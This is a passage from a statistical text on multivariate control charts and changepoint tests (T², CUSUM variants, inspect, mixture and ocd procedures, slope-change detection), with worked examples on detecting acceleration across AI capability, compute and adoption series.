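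Tang (1995), in *Mean Control Charts for Multivariate Normal Processes*, designed charts for factories with short production runs. They compare each new observation with the mean and covariances of all the earlier ones. With p series, such a chart can start only at observation p + 2, which is the eighth for six series. If there are m earlier observations, the threshold for T² becomes

F·p(m² − 1)/(m(m − p)),

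where F is the cut-off from the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. With 12 earlier dates and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200, the threshold for four series rises from 14.9 to 52. For six series it rises from 18.5 to 132.

Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score was about five standard deviations above the old trend. If the other three series had been exactly on trend that day, with a correlation of 0.6, T² would have been 49. That is more than three times the threshold for known covariances, but the chart based on 12 earlier dates still wouldn't have signaled.

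Tang's charts also stop showing a change if the analyst keeps updating the estimates. In one of his examples, the mean of one variable rose by 1.5 standard deviations after the eighth sample. The chart signaled at the ninth, then returned to a normal-looking pattern because the shifted data had entered the baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it stays short because new samples aren't added to it.

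A short record affects Healy's CUSUM much less if the chart tracks a plain average of the series. For a single new average, the 1-in-200 false-alarm threshold rises from 2.6 standard deviations with a long record to 3.2 with only 12 earlier averages.

For the undirected charts, the analyst can assume a simpler covariance matrix. If every pair of series has the same correlation, six series need seven numbers instead of 21. A block structure might use one correlation within the capability series, one within the money and adoption series, and one between the two groups, which takes nine numbers. Neither structure is ever exactly right, but with a dozen dates the resulting error may well be smaller than the sampling error in 21 separate estimates.

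Shrinkage lies between the two. The analyst takes a weighted average of the estimated matrix and the simple one:

shrunk Σ = (1 − w)·estimated Σ + w·simple Σ.

Suppose the true correlation between every two series is 0.6. With thirteen dates, each pair has about a 4% chance of an estimated correlation above 0.85, and six series have 15 pairs. If each series has variance 1, an estimate of 0.85 puts the variance of the difference between two series at 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the two then move apart by one standard deviation of a single series, the squared deviation divided by this variance is 3.3 when it should be 1.25. Shrinking the estimate halfway towards 0.6 brings the result down to 1.8. T² is sensitive to this kind of error because it gives the most weight to the combinations of series that seem to vary least.

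When the matrix is shrunk, the chart's statistic does not follow the textbook distribution, so the analyst has to find the threshold by simulation, estimating and shrinking the matrix again in every simulated record.

### Residuals that carry over

The run lengths above also assume that each date's residuals are independent of the last date's. AI series can easily break this assumption. Suppose an analyst records the best ECI score so far every three months. Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the trend line in November 2026. The line rises by 3.5 points in three months, so if nobody released a better model in that time, the next residual would still be +2.5. One strong model would therefore produce two high residuals in a row, and a chart with memory would add them up as though they were separate evidence.

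Wu measured the effect on two series. When each deviation carried over half of the previous one, the average number of observations before a false alarm fell from about 200 to 26 for the EWMA and to 22 for Crosier's CUSUM. In quarterly data, a false alarm would come every six years or so instead of every 50. Wu then raised the thresholds until the average was back to about 200, which slowed detection. For the smallest shift, the EWMA took 115 observations instead of 29, and the CUSUM took 81 instead of 34.

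Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart when monitoring multivariate time series observations*, found the same problem with T². A chart designed for one false alarm in 370 observations gave many more false alarms as the dependence grew. They corrected the covariance matrix for the dependence, which again slowed detection. With three series and samples of seven measurements, the corrected chart took an average of 7.7 samples to detect a shift of half a standard deviation of the random errors when there was no autocorrelation, and 115 when the autocorrelation was 0.7.

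A common alternative is to fit a time-series model, predict each observation from the one before, and chart the prediction errors, which are independent if the model is right. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that this method detected shifts more slowly than the corrected chart. In one case with two series and samples of three, it took 228 samples to detect a shift that the corrected chart detected in 95, and the corrected chart signaled first 68% of the time. A likely reason is that the predictions adjust to most of a lasting shift. If 70% of each deviation carries over, the model predicts that 70% of the shift will continue, so after the first date only 30% of it appears in the prediction errors.

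This comparison doesn't transfer directly to AI progress. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues assumed known process parameters and independent successive samples, with dependence only among the measurements within a sample. An AI series usually has one observation per date, and each observation depends on earlier ones. Wu's approach fits better. It simulates series with the estimated autocorrelation and no break, then raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as intended.

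Autocorrelation can also distort the estimate of Σ. When each date has one observation, some software estimates Σ from the differences between successive observations, as TIBCO's *Multivariate Quality Control Computational Details* describes. A level shift within the baseline then affects only one difference. But if half of each deviation carries over to the next observation, the differences shrink, so the estimated variances are half the true ones and T² doubles.

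### Which series caused the signal?

An alarm from an undirected chart could mean a general acceleration or a problem with one benchmark. To tell which, the first step is to split T² into a shared part and a part due to differences between the series. When all pairs have the same correlation, the two-term formula for noncentrality gives this split, with the observed residuals in place of the shifts. For example, with four series and a correlation of 0.6, if one residual is 2 and the others are 0, T² is 7.9, of which the shared part is only 0.4. If all four residuals are 2, T² is 5.7 and all of it is shared, and only this second pattern would point to a general acceleration.

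If the differences dominate, the analyst can recalculate T² without each series in turn and see how far it falls. With residuals of 2, 0, 0 and 0, leaving out the first series lowers T² by 7.9, and leaving out any other lowers it by 0.6. Because the analyst is picking the largest of four drops, that drop should exceed 6.2, the 5% cut-off for four tests, and here it does. When all four residuals are 2, leaving out any one series lowers T² by just 0.3, so an analyst who skipped the first step might conclude that no series had moved.

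Crosier's CUSUM makes this easier because it keeps a total for each series. When it signaled in the example above, the totals were 5.5 and 5.1, and the shared part made up 99% of the squared distance.

Separate charts for each series can also help identify which series changed. Fricker applied his one-sided version of Crosier's CUSUM to daily counts of respiratory complaints at five hospitals, and ran a separate CUSUM for each hospital alongside it. On four occasions, the joint chart and the first separate chart to signal did so within a day of each other, and the separate charts showed which hospitals were involved. On another occasion only the joint chart signaled, so the separate charts did not show which hospital was responsible.

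## Breaks in a few series or in many

An analyst looking back over a finished record often doesn't know when a break happened or how many series it affected. A new training method that raised scores only on coding benchmarks would cause a sparse break, which affects few of the monitored series. A general acceleration would be a dense break, which affects most of them. A test that is good at finding one kind tends to be poor at finding the other.

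### A contrast for each series and date

Offline tests usually start by comparing the average of a series before a candidate date with its average afterwards. If the record has n dates and t of them come before the candidate break, the CUSUM contrast is

z = √(t(n − t)/n) · (average after − average before)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in that series. The square root gives z a standard deviation of 1 at every candidate date when there is no break. With 13 dates and a candidate break after the ninth, the square root is 1.66, so averages that differ by 1.2σ give a z of 2.0. Unlike the CUSUM chart, this contrast has no allowance and never resets to zero.

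Twenty series with 13 dates give a table of contrasts with 20 rows, one per series, and 12 columns, one per candidate date. Most tests combine the contrasts in each column into a single number and then take the largest of the 12. They differ in how they combine the contrasts.

### Twenty series at one date

Suppose the analyst has fixed the date in advance, so there is only one column, and the 20 series are independent. The sum of squares adds up the 20 values of z². With noise alone, this sum averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 in 5% of cases. The maximum test uses only the largest absolute value of z. Its threshold at the same 5% level is 3.02, from the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

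If one series has z = 3.5 and the rest are noise, the sum of squares is about 12.3 + 19 = 31.3, just below its limit, while the maximum is well above its own limit. If every series has instead shifted by one standard error, the expected sum is 40. The sum of squares then detects the break 77% of the time, compared with only 35% for the maximum, because no single series stands out.

When the date is unknown, both limits have to rise. With 13 dates and at least two on each side of the break, there are ten candidate dates. Dividing the 5% among them raises the limit for the sum of squares to 40.0 and the limit for the maximum to 3.66, so a z of 3.5 no longer passes. This correction is stricter than necessary because contrasts at neighbouring dates are highly correlated (0.86 for the two middle dates). Simulating the whole search would give somewhat lower limits.

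### Between the sum and the maximum

Suppose three of the 20 contrasts are 2.5 and the other 17 are 0.7, a typical size for noise. The sum of squares is 27.1 and the maximum is 2.5, so neither test detects a break at a fixed date. But noise alone would produce three or more contrasts of at least 2.5 in absolute value in only about one column in 540.

A thresholded sum leaves out small contrasts. If the analyst adds only the squares of contrasts above 2 or below -2, the sum here is 18.75. Noise alone produces a sum above 16.1 in about 5% of cases, so this test does signal a break.

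The result depends on the exact form of the sum. *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* (Liu, Gao and Samworth, 2019) subtracts from each surviving square the average square of noise that passes the same threshold, which is 5.75 for a threshold of 2. This version gives only 1.5 here, below its 5% limit, which would be about 3.2. It favors contrasts far above the threshold, and the contrasts here are only 2.5.

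The next table compares the tests when the squared shifts always add up to 16, with each shift measured in standard errors. The break date is fixed, the series are independent, and all the shifts are upward. The last column shows the directed test, which signals a break when the average z is unusually high.

| Series that shift | Sum of squares | Maximum | Thresholded sum | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
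| 1, by 4 | 65% | 84% | 70% | 23% |
| 4, by 2 each | 65% | 51% | 63% | 56% |
| 16, by 1 each | 65% | 30% | 52% | 97% |

The thresholded sum always ranks second among the three undirected tests. With only 20 series, a simple alternative is to run the sum of squares and the maximum together, each at 2.5%. The pair has at least 79% power in the first row and at least 54% in the others. But the average z is far better than any of these for testing whether AI progress has accelerated across the board, as long as the series really are independent.

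A thresholded sum also requires choosing a threshold. Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, notes that series with stronger autocorrelation need higher thresholds, so each series may need its own. Two methods avoid setting thresholds by sorting the contrasts by size and using the data to determine how many to count.

Farida Enikeeva and Zaid Harchaoui's scan adds up z² − 1 for the m largest contrasts and divides the sum by √(2m), for every m from 1 to the number of series. In the example with three contrasts of 2.5, the result is 3.7 for m = 1, 6.4 for m = 3 and 1.1 for m = 20. Different values of m need different limits because there are 1,140 ways to choose three series out of 20 but only 20 ways to choose one. The complete test signals a break if either the scan or an ordinary sum of squares passes its limit. *High-dimensional, multiscale online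 changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2020) also combines statistics for breaks in a few series with statistics for breaks in many, for data that arrive one date at a time.

Cho's double CUSUM treats the sorted contrasts like a time series and looks for a drop in their size. For p series and the m largest contrasts, it calculates

√(m(2p − m)/(2p)) · (average of the m largest − sum of the rest/(2p − m)).

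In the same example, this is 2.0 for m = 1, rises to 3.6 for m = 3 and falls to 3.1 for m = 20, so the method picks out the right three series. The 2p in the formula in effect adds p imaginary series that never change. Without them, the factor in front would shrink once m passed half the series, which would lower the score of widespread breaks. Cho also considers other powers of this factor in place of the square root. A power of zero suits breaks in only a few series, and the final version of the test combines it with the square root.

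### Inspect

The tests so far combine each column separately. The inspect method, from Wang and Samworth (2017), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, uses the whole table to choose one set of weights for the series. A real break raises the contrasts of the affected series at many candidate dates around the true one, and in roughly the same proportions at each date. The method has four steps:

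1. Calculate the table of CUSUM contrasts.
2. Move every entry towards zero by an amount λ, and set entries smaller than λ to zero. This is the faster of two versions that Wang and Samworth give. They recommend λ = √(½·log(p·log n)), which is 1.40 for 20 series and 13 dates.
3. Find the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the rows as large as possible over all dates. These weights are the leading left singular vector of the shrunken table.
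4. Apply the weights to the original contrasts. This leaves one row, which the analyst treats as a single series, taking its largest value as the test statistic and the date of that value as the estimated break.

For example, suppose series A has contrasts of 2.0, 3.4 and 2.2 at three neighbouring dates, series B has 1.5, 2.6 and 1.8, and no other entry in the table exceeds 1.4. Step 2 reduces A's contrasts to 0.6, 2.0 and 0.8 and B's to 0.1, 1.2 and 0.4, and sets every other entry to zero. Step 3 gives A a weight of 0.87 and B a weight of 0.49. The projected contrasts are 2.5, 4.2 and 2.8, so inspect puts the break at the second date with a statistic of 4.2.

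A value of 4.2 would be very strong evidence of a break if the analyst had chosen the weights beforehand. Because the weights come from the same data, the threshold has to be higher. The practical way to find it is to run all four steps on simulated records without a break. The original method also requires a value for every series at every date, but statisticians have since extended it to handle missing data.

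Wang and Samworth compared inspect with the other methods on simulated data. Their test measured how accurately each method dated a break that was known to exist, which isn't quite the same as detecting one. With 500 independent series and 1,000 dates, the typical (root mean squared) errors, in dates, were:

| Series that shift | Inspect | Scan | Double CUSUM | Maximum | Sum of squares | Thresholded sum |
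|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 65.4 | 101.1 |
| All 500 | 36.8 | 77.4 | 137.8 | 142.6 | 72.8 | 114.8 |

Inspect was the most accurate in both rows, even though it was designed for sparse breaks. However, the shifts in the second row were uneven, with the largest accounting for about 15% of the total squared shift. Inspect would probably have had more difficulty if all 500 series had risen by the same amount.

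### Where sparse ends and dense begins

How many series must move before a break counts as dense? Liu and colleagues answered this by asking how large a break must be before any test can detect it reliably. They assumed p independent series with normal noise of variance 1 and a level shift in at most s of them. They measured the size of the break by

ρ² = t(n − t)/n · (sum of the squared shifts),

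which is the noncentrality of the column at the true break date. The minimax rate is the order of size that ρ² must reach for the best possible test to work even against the least favourable break. They proved that it is

- √(p·log log 8n) if s is at least √(p·log log 8n)
- the larger of s·log(e·p·log log(8n)/s²) and log log 8n if s is smaller.

The boundary between sparse and dense is therefore √(p·log log 8n). For 40 benchmarks with 13 dates it is 7.8, or about a fifth of them. With 1,000 dates it would rise only to 9.4. If the break date is known, the boundary is √40, or 6.3.

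A sum of squares achieves the rate in the dense regime, and a thresholded sum achieves it in the sparse regime. An analyst who doesn't know s can run the test for a range of values and report a break if any version detects one, which loses only a constant factor. The tests compare the first t observations with the last t only for t = 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to half the record, so 13 dates require three comparisons. These are enough to show that a break exists, but not to date it.

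*Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2020) uses a penalty that puts the boundary in nearly the same place. The penalty is a fixed amount plus 2·log p for each series included in a break, up to a cap, beyond which the test includes all the series. With 40 series and 13 dates, the penalty reaches the cap at 8.2 series. The agreement is partly luck, because this boundary grows faster with p than √p does.

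The minimax result holds for any number of series, but only up to constant factors, and for 40 benchmarks those factors matter more than the formula. The formula gives 5.1 when one series shifts, 9.4 when four do and 7.8 when eight or more do. The drop from 9.4 to 7.8 comes from ignoring the constants. The true difficulty can't fall, because "at most eight series" includes every case of "at most four".

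For 40 independent series and a fixed break date, an exact calculation shows that 80% power requires a ρ² of about 28 with the sum of squares, or about 16 with the maximum if the whole shift is in one series. The formula for a known date gives 6.3 and 4.7. It correctly ranks the sparse break as easier to detect, but its values are too low to estimate how large a break an analyst could detect. The proof is even less suited to that, because its guarantee of a combined error rate of 10% requires ρ² to be at least 16,000 times the formula's value.

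### When the series are correlated

The limits above fail when the residuals are correlated. If every pair of the 20 series has a correlation of 0.6, the sum of squares exceeds 31.4 about 17% of the time even when no series has a break. Cho found in simulations that both limits Enikeeva and Harchaoui proposed for their scan were too sensitive to correlation between series.

Raising the limit restores the false-alarm rate, but the analyst still has to decide whether the test should model the correlations. Tveten and colleagues simulated 100 series with a temporary shift lasting ten observations, and compared a test that models the correlation with one that doesn't, both set to the same false-alarm rate. When only one series shifted, modelling the correlation raised the power, and the gain grew with the correlation. When all 100 shifted equally and the correlation was 0.9, the test that didn't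 model it was more powerful. The choice made almost no difference if every pair had a correlation below about 0.2.

The 20-series example gives the same pattern. Here is the power at a fixed date when the correlation is 0.6 and both tests have correct 5% limits:

| What happened | Plain sum of squares | Sum weighted by Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| One series up by 3.5 | 10% | 94% |
| All 20 up by 1 | 25% | 9% |

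Shared noise dominates the plain sum, so the sum is almost a test of the average and misses a single series that departs from the rest. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ instead misses a break shared by all the series, as it did with four series. The directed test on the average has 35% power in the second row.

Liu and colleagues derived how correlation changes the minimax rate when all series are equally correlated. With 40 series and 13 dates, a correlation of 0.6 raises the rate from 7.8 to 37.5 for a break that may affect every series, but lowers it to 0.4 times its value under independence for a break in one or two series. Their test for the sparse case subtracts the median contrast at each date from all the others, because the median estimates the shared noise well when few series have moved. Applied to AI benchmarks, the test could show that coding had pulled ahead of everything else.

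Inspect needs a similar correction. Wang and Samworth multiply the estimated weights by an estimate of Σ⁻¹ before projecting, which reduced the dating error in their simulations. With 20 series and 13 dates, however, the ordinary estimate of Σ has no inverse, so the analyst would have to assume a simpler structure for Σ.

### Breaks in slope

All the methods above look for a change in the level of otherwise flat series. Capability series rise steadily, and the break of most interest is a change in slope. Fitting one straight line to each series and testing the residuals for a level shift can miss this kind of break. If the slope increases halfway through the record, the residuals are high at both ends and low in the middle, so their averages before and after the break are nearly the same.

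Suppose 13 ECI scores come 53 days apart with a noise standard deviation of 1.2 points, and growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year at the seventh score. The expected level-shift contrast has an absolute value below 1 at the true break but about 3 after the third and tenth scores, so the test would place the break at the wrong dates.

The remedy is to change the contrast. For a candidate break at date T, take the bend max(0, t − T), fit a straight line to it, and keep the residuals w. The slope contrast is then

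z = (sum of w·y)/(σ·√(sum of w²)),

where y is the original series. Removing the straight line from the bend means that the old level and the old slope have no effect on z. In the ECI example, the expected z at the seventh score is 5.8. If the growth rate doubles at the eleventh score, with only two more to follow, it is 2.8.

Taking differences between successive scores turns a slope change into a level shift, which seems simpler, but comparing the average difference before and after the seventh score lowers the expected z from 5.8 to 4.1. The average of several successive differences depends only on the first and last scores, so this comparison uses only three of the 13 scores.

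Once every series has a slope contrast, the sum, the maximum and the other combinations work as before. Their limits are also the same at a fixed date with independent normal noise. If both level and slope may have changed, each series needs two contrasts. The 5% limit for the sum of squares over 20 series then rises from 31.4 to 55.8, so allowing for a level shift that didn't happen reduces power. The minimax rates and the accuracy guarantees for inspect assume a level shift, so they don't apply to slope changes.

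### Forty benchmarks and thirteen dates

Much of the theory behind these tests is for hundreds or thousands of series, but in AI progress data, having too few dates may be a bigger problem than having too few series. One of Wang and Samworth's theorems gives a lower bound on the chance that inspect dates a single break accurately. The bound subtracts 9/log(n/2) from 1, where n is the number of dates, so it is negative and therefore uninformative unless the record has more than 16,000 dates. Their real-data example had 43 series, close to the number of benchmarks an analyst might follow, but each series had 2,215 measurements along the genome. The default threshold gave 254 changepoints, partly because of outliers, and Wang and Samworth plotted only the 30 strongest.

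The number of series is less of an obstacle. Tveten and colleagues found much the same pattern with ten simulated series as with 100. But with five series of sensor data from an industrial pump, they had to multiply their theoretical penalty by 11 to reduce the output to four faulty periods, the number engineers had identified. Three of the four detected periods fell within known faults. The theory did not account for autocorrelation or the remaining drift in the data, and AI series can have both.

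For a few dozen benchmarks, an analyst can replace the theoretical limits with simulated ones, as with the control charts, as long as each simulation repeats the whole search, including the choice of date. Cho similarly uses a bootstrap, which builds artificial records from the data while preserving correlation between series and over time. Correlations estimated from thirteen dates are very imprecise, so it makes sense to repeat the simulation with higher and lower values and check whether the break is still detected.

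## Detecting a change as data arrive when the affected series are unknown

An analyst who follows 20 series live has to decide after every release whether to raise an alarm, without knowing whether a break would be sparse or dense. A break shifts an unknown subset of the series at an unknown date, each by an unknown amount. The aim is to detect it with the shortest delay for a fixed average run length between false alarms. If the analyst knew which series shift and by how much, Healy's CUSUM would be the best chart. The methods below are designed to come as close as possible to its performance without that knowledge. Most assume that residuals have a variance of 1 and are independent, both between series and over time.

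### The sum and the maximum

In 2010 Yajun Mei proposed running an ordinary CUSUM on every series and adding up the totals. Xie and Siegmund (2013) simulated this rule in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, using 100 series and an allowance of k = 0.5. A threshold of 88.5 gave an average run length of about 5,000 observations.

Noise alone keeps each total at about 0.53 on average, so the sum of all 100 is around 53 before anything changes. If one series then shifts up by one standard deviation, its total rises by about half a point per observation, and it would need about 70 observations to lift the sum to the alarm threshold by itself. Random rises in the other 99 totals shorten the delay, but it still averaged 53.2 observations.

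The opposite approach is to signal when any single series looks unusual enough. For each series and each possible start date, let U be the sum of the residuals since that date divided by the square root of their number. For the same run length, the largest U has to exceed about 5.1. If one series shifts, its U grows as the square root of the number of observations and exceeds this threshold after 25.5 observations on average, half the delay of Mei's sum. If all 100 series shift, the delay falls only to 7.2, compared with 3.0 for the sum, because the maximum uses only the series whose noise raises U the most and leaves out the other 99.

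### The mixture procedure

Xie and Siegmund's own method lies between the two. For each candidate date, it calculates U for every series and replaces negative values with zero, so that only rises count. U²/2 is then the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit an upward shift since that date than no shift. The method softens each ratio and adds up the results:

statistic = sum over series of log(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(U²/2)).

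Here p₀ is the fraction of series that the analyst expects a break to affect. The chart takes the largest value of the statistic over recent candidate dates and signals when that value passes a threshold.

The softening reduces weak evidence much more than strong evidence. Here is the contribution of a weak series, with U = 1, and a strong one, with U = 4:

| p₀ | Weak series | Strong series | Weak series needed to equal a strong one |
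|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no softening) | 0.50 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 5.7 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 3.4 | 530 |

Without softening, 100 unaffected series add 25 on average to the detection statistic at the true break date. The threshold for a run length of 5,000 is 53.5, so the real shift must add the remaining 28. With p₀ = 0.1, the unaffected series add about 5 and the threshold is 19.5, so the shift must add 14.

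Xie and Siegmund compared the average delays when some of the 100 series shift up by one standard deviation:

| Series that shift | Maximum | Mei's sum | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 | Mixture, p₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

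The mixture with p₀ = 0.1 is slower than the maximum only when a single series shifts, and it is faster than Mei's sum in every row. Mei's sum is slower partly because it allows each CUSUM to start at a different date, which adds noise when all the series change at the same time. This could help, though, if a change reaches the series at different times.

Setting p₀ wrong by a factor of about three has little effect on the detection delay. When three series shift, p₀ = 0.1 gives a delay of 14.3 observations in a separate set of simulations, and the correct value of 0.03 gives 14.2. Xie and Siegmund conclude that too large a value does less harm than too small a one, but the table supports this only for moderate errors. Using p₀ = 1 when one series shifts adds 21 observations to the delay, while using p₀ = 0.1 when all of them shift adds none.

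An analyst who does not know how many series a break would affect can run two mixtures, each with a higher threshold than it would have alone, and signal when either crosses its threshold. With 400 series, Xie and Siegmund compared a pair of mixtures, with p₀ = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.33, against a single mixture with p₀ = 0.1. The pair cut the detection delay from 23.3 observations to 17.8 for a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in one series, and from 14.4 to 12.3 for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in 160 series.

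### The ocd algorithm

The mixture procedure tries every start date within a window, which was 200 observations long in these simulations. The ocd algorithm of Chen and colleagues (short for "online changepoint detection") lets the individual series suggest the start dates instead. After each observation, it does the following:

1. Update a CUSUM for every series, with separate versions for several sizes of shift in each direction.
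2. For each CUSUM, note how many observations have passed since it was last at zero. This is a guess at how long ago a change began.
3. Add up every other series' residuals over that same stretch, divide by the square root of its length, and square the result.
4. Combine these squares in two ways. The dense statistic adds all of them. The sparse statistic adds only those from series whose value before squaring exceeds a cut-off, which is √(2·log p) for p series in the practical version.
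5. Signal if the largest CUSUM, dense statistic or sparse statistic passes its own threshold.

For example, suppose the CUSUM for one of 20 benchmarks was last at zero four observations ago. If another benchmark's last four residuals add up to 6, its value is 6/√4 = 3, and it adds the square, 9, to both the dense and sparse sums. A third benchmark whose last four residuals add up to 2 has a value of 1. It adds 1 to the dense sum but nothing to the sparse one, because its value is below the cut-off of 2.4 for 20 series.

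Chen and colleagues tested ocd on 100 series with a run length of 5,000, keeping the noncentrality of each observation at 1. When five series shifted, ocd took 46.9 observations to detect the change, the mixture took 47.3 and an adapted version of Mei's rule took 125.9. When all 100 shifted, the delays were 74.4, 89.6 and 268.3. The gap between ocd and the mixture was much wider for small shifts. With a noncentrality of 1/16 spread over all the series, ocd took 1,006 observations and the mixture took 3,598, because the mixture's window of 200 observations was too short to gather enough evidence.

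That advantage matters little for AI data, where no record is long enough to fill the window. The algorithm's other main advantage, that its memory and computing needs don't grow with the number of past observations, also matters little here. Its combination of three statistics is more useful because it removes the need to choose p₀. The analyst still has to choose the smallest total shift worth detecting, but setting it four times too high or too low changed the overall delay only modestly in most of the simulations.

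The algorithm assumes uncorrelated series. For correlated series, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the covariance matrix Σ from a period without a change and then whitening the data, which means multiplying the residuals by the inverse square root of Σ to remove the correlation.

### How close these methods come to the best possible delay

If the analyst knew which series would change and how, the shortest achievable delay would be about

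log γ / I,

where γ is the average run length without a change and I is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per observation. For a level shift, I is half the noncentrality. With a noncentrality of 1 and γ = 5,000, the formula gives 17 observations. The 46.9 that ocd needed for five shifted series out of 100 is nearly three times as long, and most of the difference is the price of not knowing the subset and the sizes of the shifts.

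A rule is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows, but the difference between the two can still grow without limit. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, proved a stronger property for several rules, including a version of the mixture procedure that specifies the sizes of the shifts in advance. The difference between their delay and the best possible delay stays bounded as γ grows, whichever series change. For the mixture this holds for any p₀, which helps explain why a wrong value does so little damage. Mei's sum is only first-order optimal.

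The result for the mixture requires independent series. Fellouris and Sokolov also give a rule that allows correlated series, provided the analyst knows the covariances and successive observations are independent. The rule runs a CUSUM for each nonempty subset of the series, using Σ⁻¹ to weight the series as Healy's chart does, and signals when any CUSUM passes its threshold. This is practical for an analyst who follows the ECI, the time horizon, compute and adoption, because four series have only 15 such subsets. It would also avoid the problem that Healy's chart had when only three of the four series rose.

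The added delay is bounded but can still be large, because 20 series have over a million subsets. If all subsets receive equal weight, the theorem guarantees the run length when each threshold is raised by the natural logarithm of the number of subsets, which is 2.7 for four series and 13.9 for 20. For a noncentrality of 1, this could add about 5 observations to the delay with four series and 28 with 20. Thresholds set by simulation would be lower, and the analyst can also give more weight to plausible subsets, such as all the capability series together.

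*Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection in Multistream Data* (Tartakovsky, 2018) makes the weakest assumptions about dependence. Observations can be dependent over time and between series, as long as the analyst has a model of that dependence. The analyst also assigns prior probabilities to the possible break dates, affected subsets and shift sizes. The detection rule averages the likelihood ratio over these priors and signals when the posterior probability of a change is high enough.

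This rule is first-order optimal as the false-alarm probability approaches zero. Its false-alarm guarantee holds at any record length, which is more useful for short records. If the rule signals only once the probability that a change has happened reaches 95%, the chance of a false alarm, averaged over the prior for the break date, is at most 5%. The guarantee requires the right model of the data before the change, and Tartakovsky notes that the calculation is difficult in general unless the series are independent. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (Tartakovsky and Spivak, 2023) extends the theory to data whose distribution keeps changing over time.

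### Changes in slope

After a slope change, the distribution does keep changing, because the residuals from the old trend grow with every observation. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapted the mixture procedure to this case. They fit a trend to earlier data, subtract it, and replace the plain sum in U with a weighted one. For a candidate break after observation k, with x for a series' residuals in standard deviations and t for the latest observation,

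U = (1·x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + 2·x₍ₖ₊₂₎ + … + (t − k)·xₜ) / √(1² + 2² + … + (t − k)²).

The weights rise linearly, as the expected residuals do. Suppose the last four residuals are 0.5, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.2. With weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 16.5 and the divisor is √30, so U is 3.0. The level-shift version gives 5.4/√4, or 2.7. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that negative values of U also count, so the chart detects slowdowns as well as accelerations.

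With 100 series and p₀ = 0.3, the threshold is 46.3 for an average run length of 5,000 and 47.6 for 10,000. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore requires only slightly more evidence. Cao and colleagues also derived an approximate upper bound on the delay:

delay ≤ ((b − a·log p₀ − (N − a)·g) / (Δ²/6))^(1/3).

Here b is the threshold, N is the number of series, a is the number affected, and g is the average contribution of an unaffected series. Δ² is the sum of the squared slope changes, each measured in standard deviations per observation. The cube root appears because the evidence in favour of a break grows as the cube of the time since it happened. In simulations with 100 series, of which ten changed slope, the average delays at a run length of 5,000 were:

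| Slope change per observation | Fixed p₀ | Adaptive p₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.2 | 38.6 |
| 0.03 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| 0.05 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| 0.09 | 12.7 | 10.1 |

A slope change nine times as steep shortened the delay by a factor of 4.25, close to the implied factor of 4.33, the cube root of 9². The adaptive version sets p₀ separately for each series, at 2/3 if that series' U has recently exceeded 2 and 1/3 otherwise.

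Pooling series speeds up detection less for slope changes than for level shifts, because the delay for a slope change falls only with the cube root of the noncentrality. Doubling the noncentrality roughly halves the delay for a level shift but shortens it by only about a fifth for a slope change. If the ECI's growth rate rose by a quarter, with records 53 days apart and a scatter of 1.2 points, the slope change Δ would be 0.42 standard deviations per release. For a run length γ of 200, the leading term of the best possible delay, (6·log γ/Δ²)^(1/3), would be 5.6 releases. If three other series changed slope equally at the same time, it would fall to 3.5 releases with independent residuals, but only to 5.0 with a correlation of 0.6.

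Cao and colleagues handle correlated series by whitening them, which requires knowing Σ. The whitened series are independent, but each is a mixture of the originals. With four series and a correlation of 0.6, a change of 1 in one series becomes 1.34 in one whitened series and −0.25 in each of the others. A break in one series therefore affects all four whitened series, so they set p₀ to 1. An analyst who wants to detect only accelerations cannot simply ignore falls in the whitened series, because a rise in one original series lowers some of them.

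In simulations, the level-shift mixture detected slope changes almost as quickly as the version with triangular weights, but it dated them much less accurately. An analyst who only wants an alarm could therefore use either version, but the triangular weights are better for estimating when the acceleration began.

### Ten to thirty release dates

At one release every 53 days, an average run length of 5,000 is about 726 years. A more useful target is the chance of a false alarm during the period the analyst will be watching. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential for these charts, so a 5% chance within 30 releases corresponds to an average run length of about 585 releases. As with the offline tests, the analyst can simulate 30-release records without a break and set the threshold at the level that the chart's statistic exceeds in only 5% of them.

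The optimality theorems are less helpful because they ignore a bounded part of the delay, which matters a lot when delays are short, as they are here. For a known shift with a noncentrality of 1 and a run length of 200, the approximation log γ / I gives a delay of 10.6 observations, but Healy's CUSUM takes 7.4. That error of about three observations is as large as many of the differences between methods.

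A bigger problem is that all these guarantees assume the old trend is known. Chen and colleagues tried ocd on ground-motion data from 39 sensors in California, where it signaled a change 9.8 seconds after a small earthquake. They had estimated each sensor's mean and variance from 3,840 measurements taken over four minutes, whereas an AI series may have only 13 measurements.

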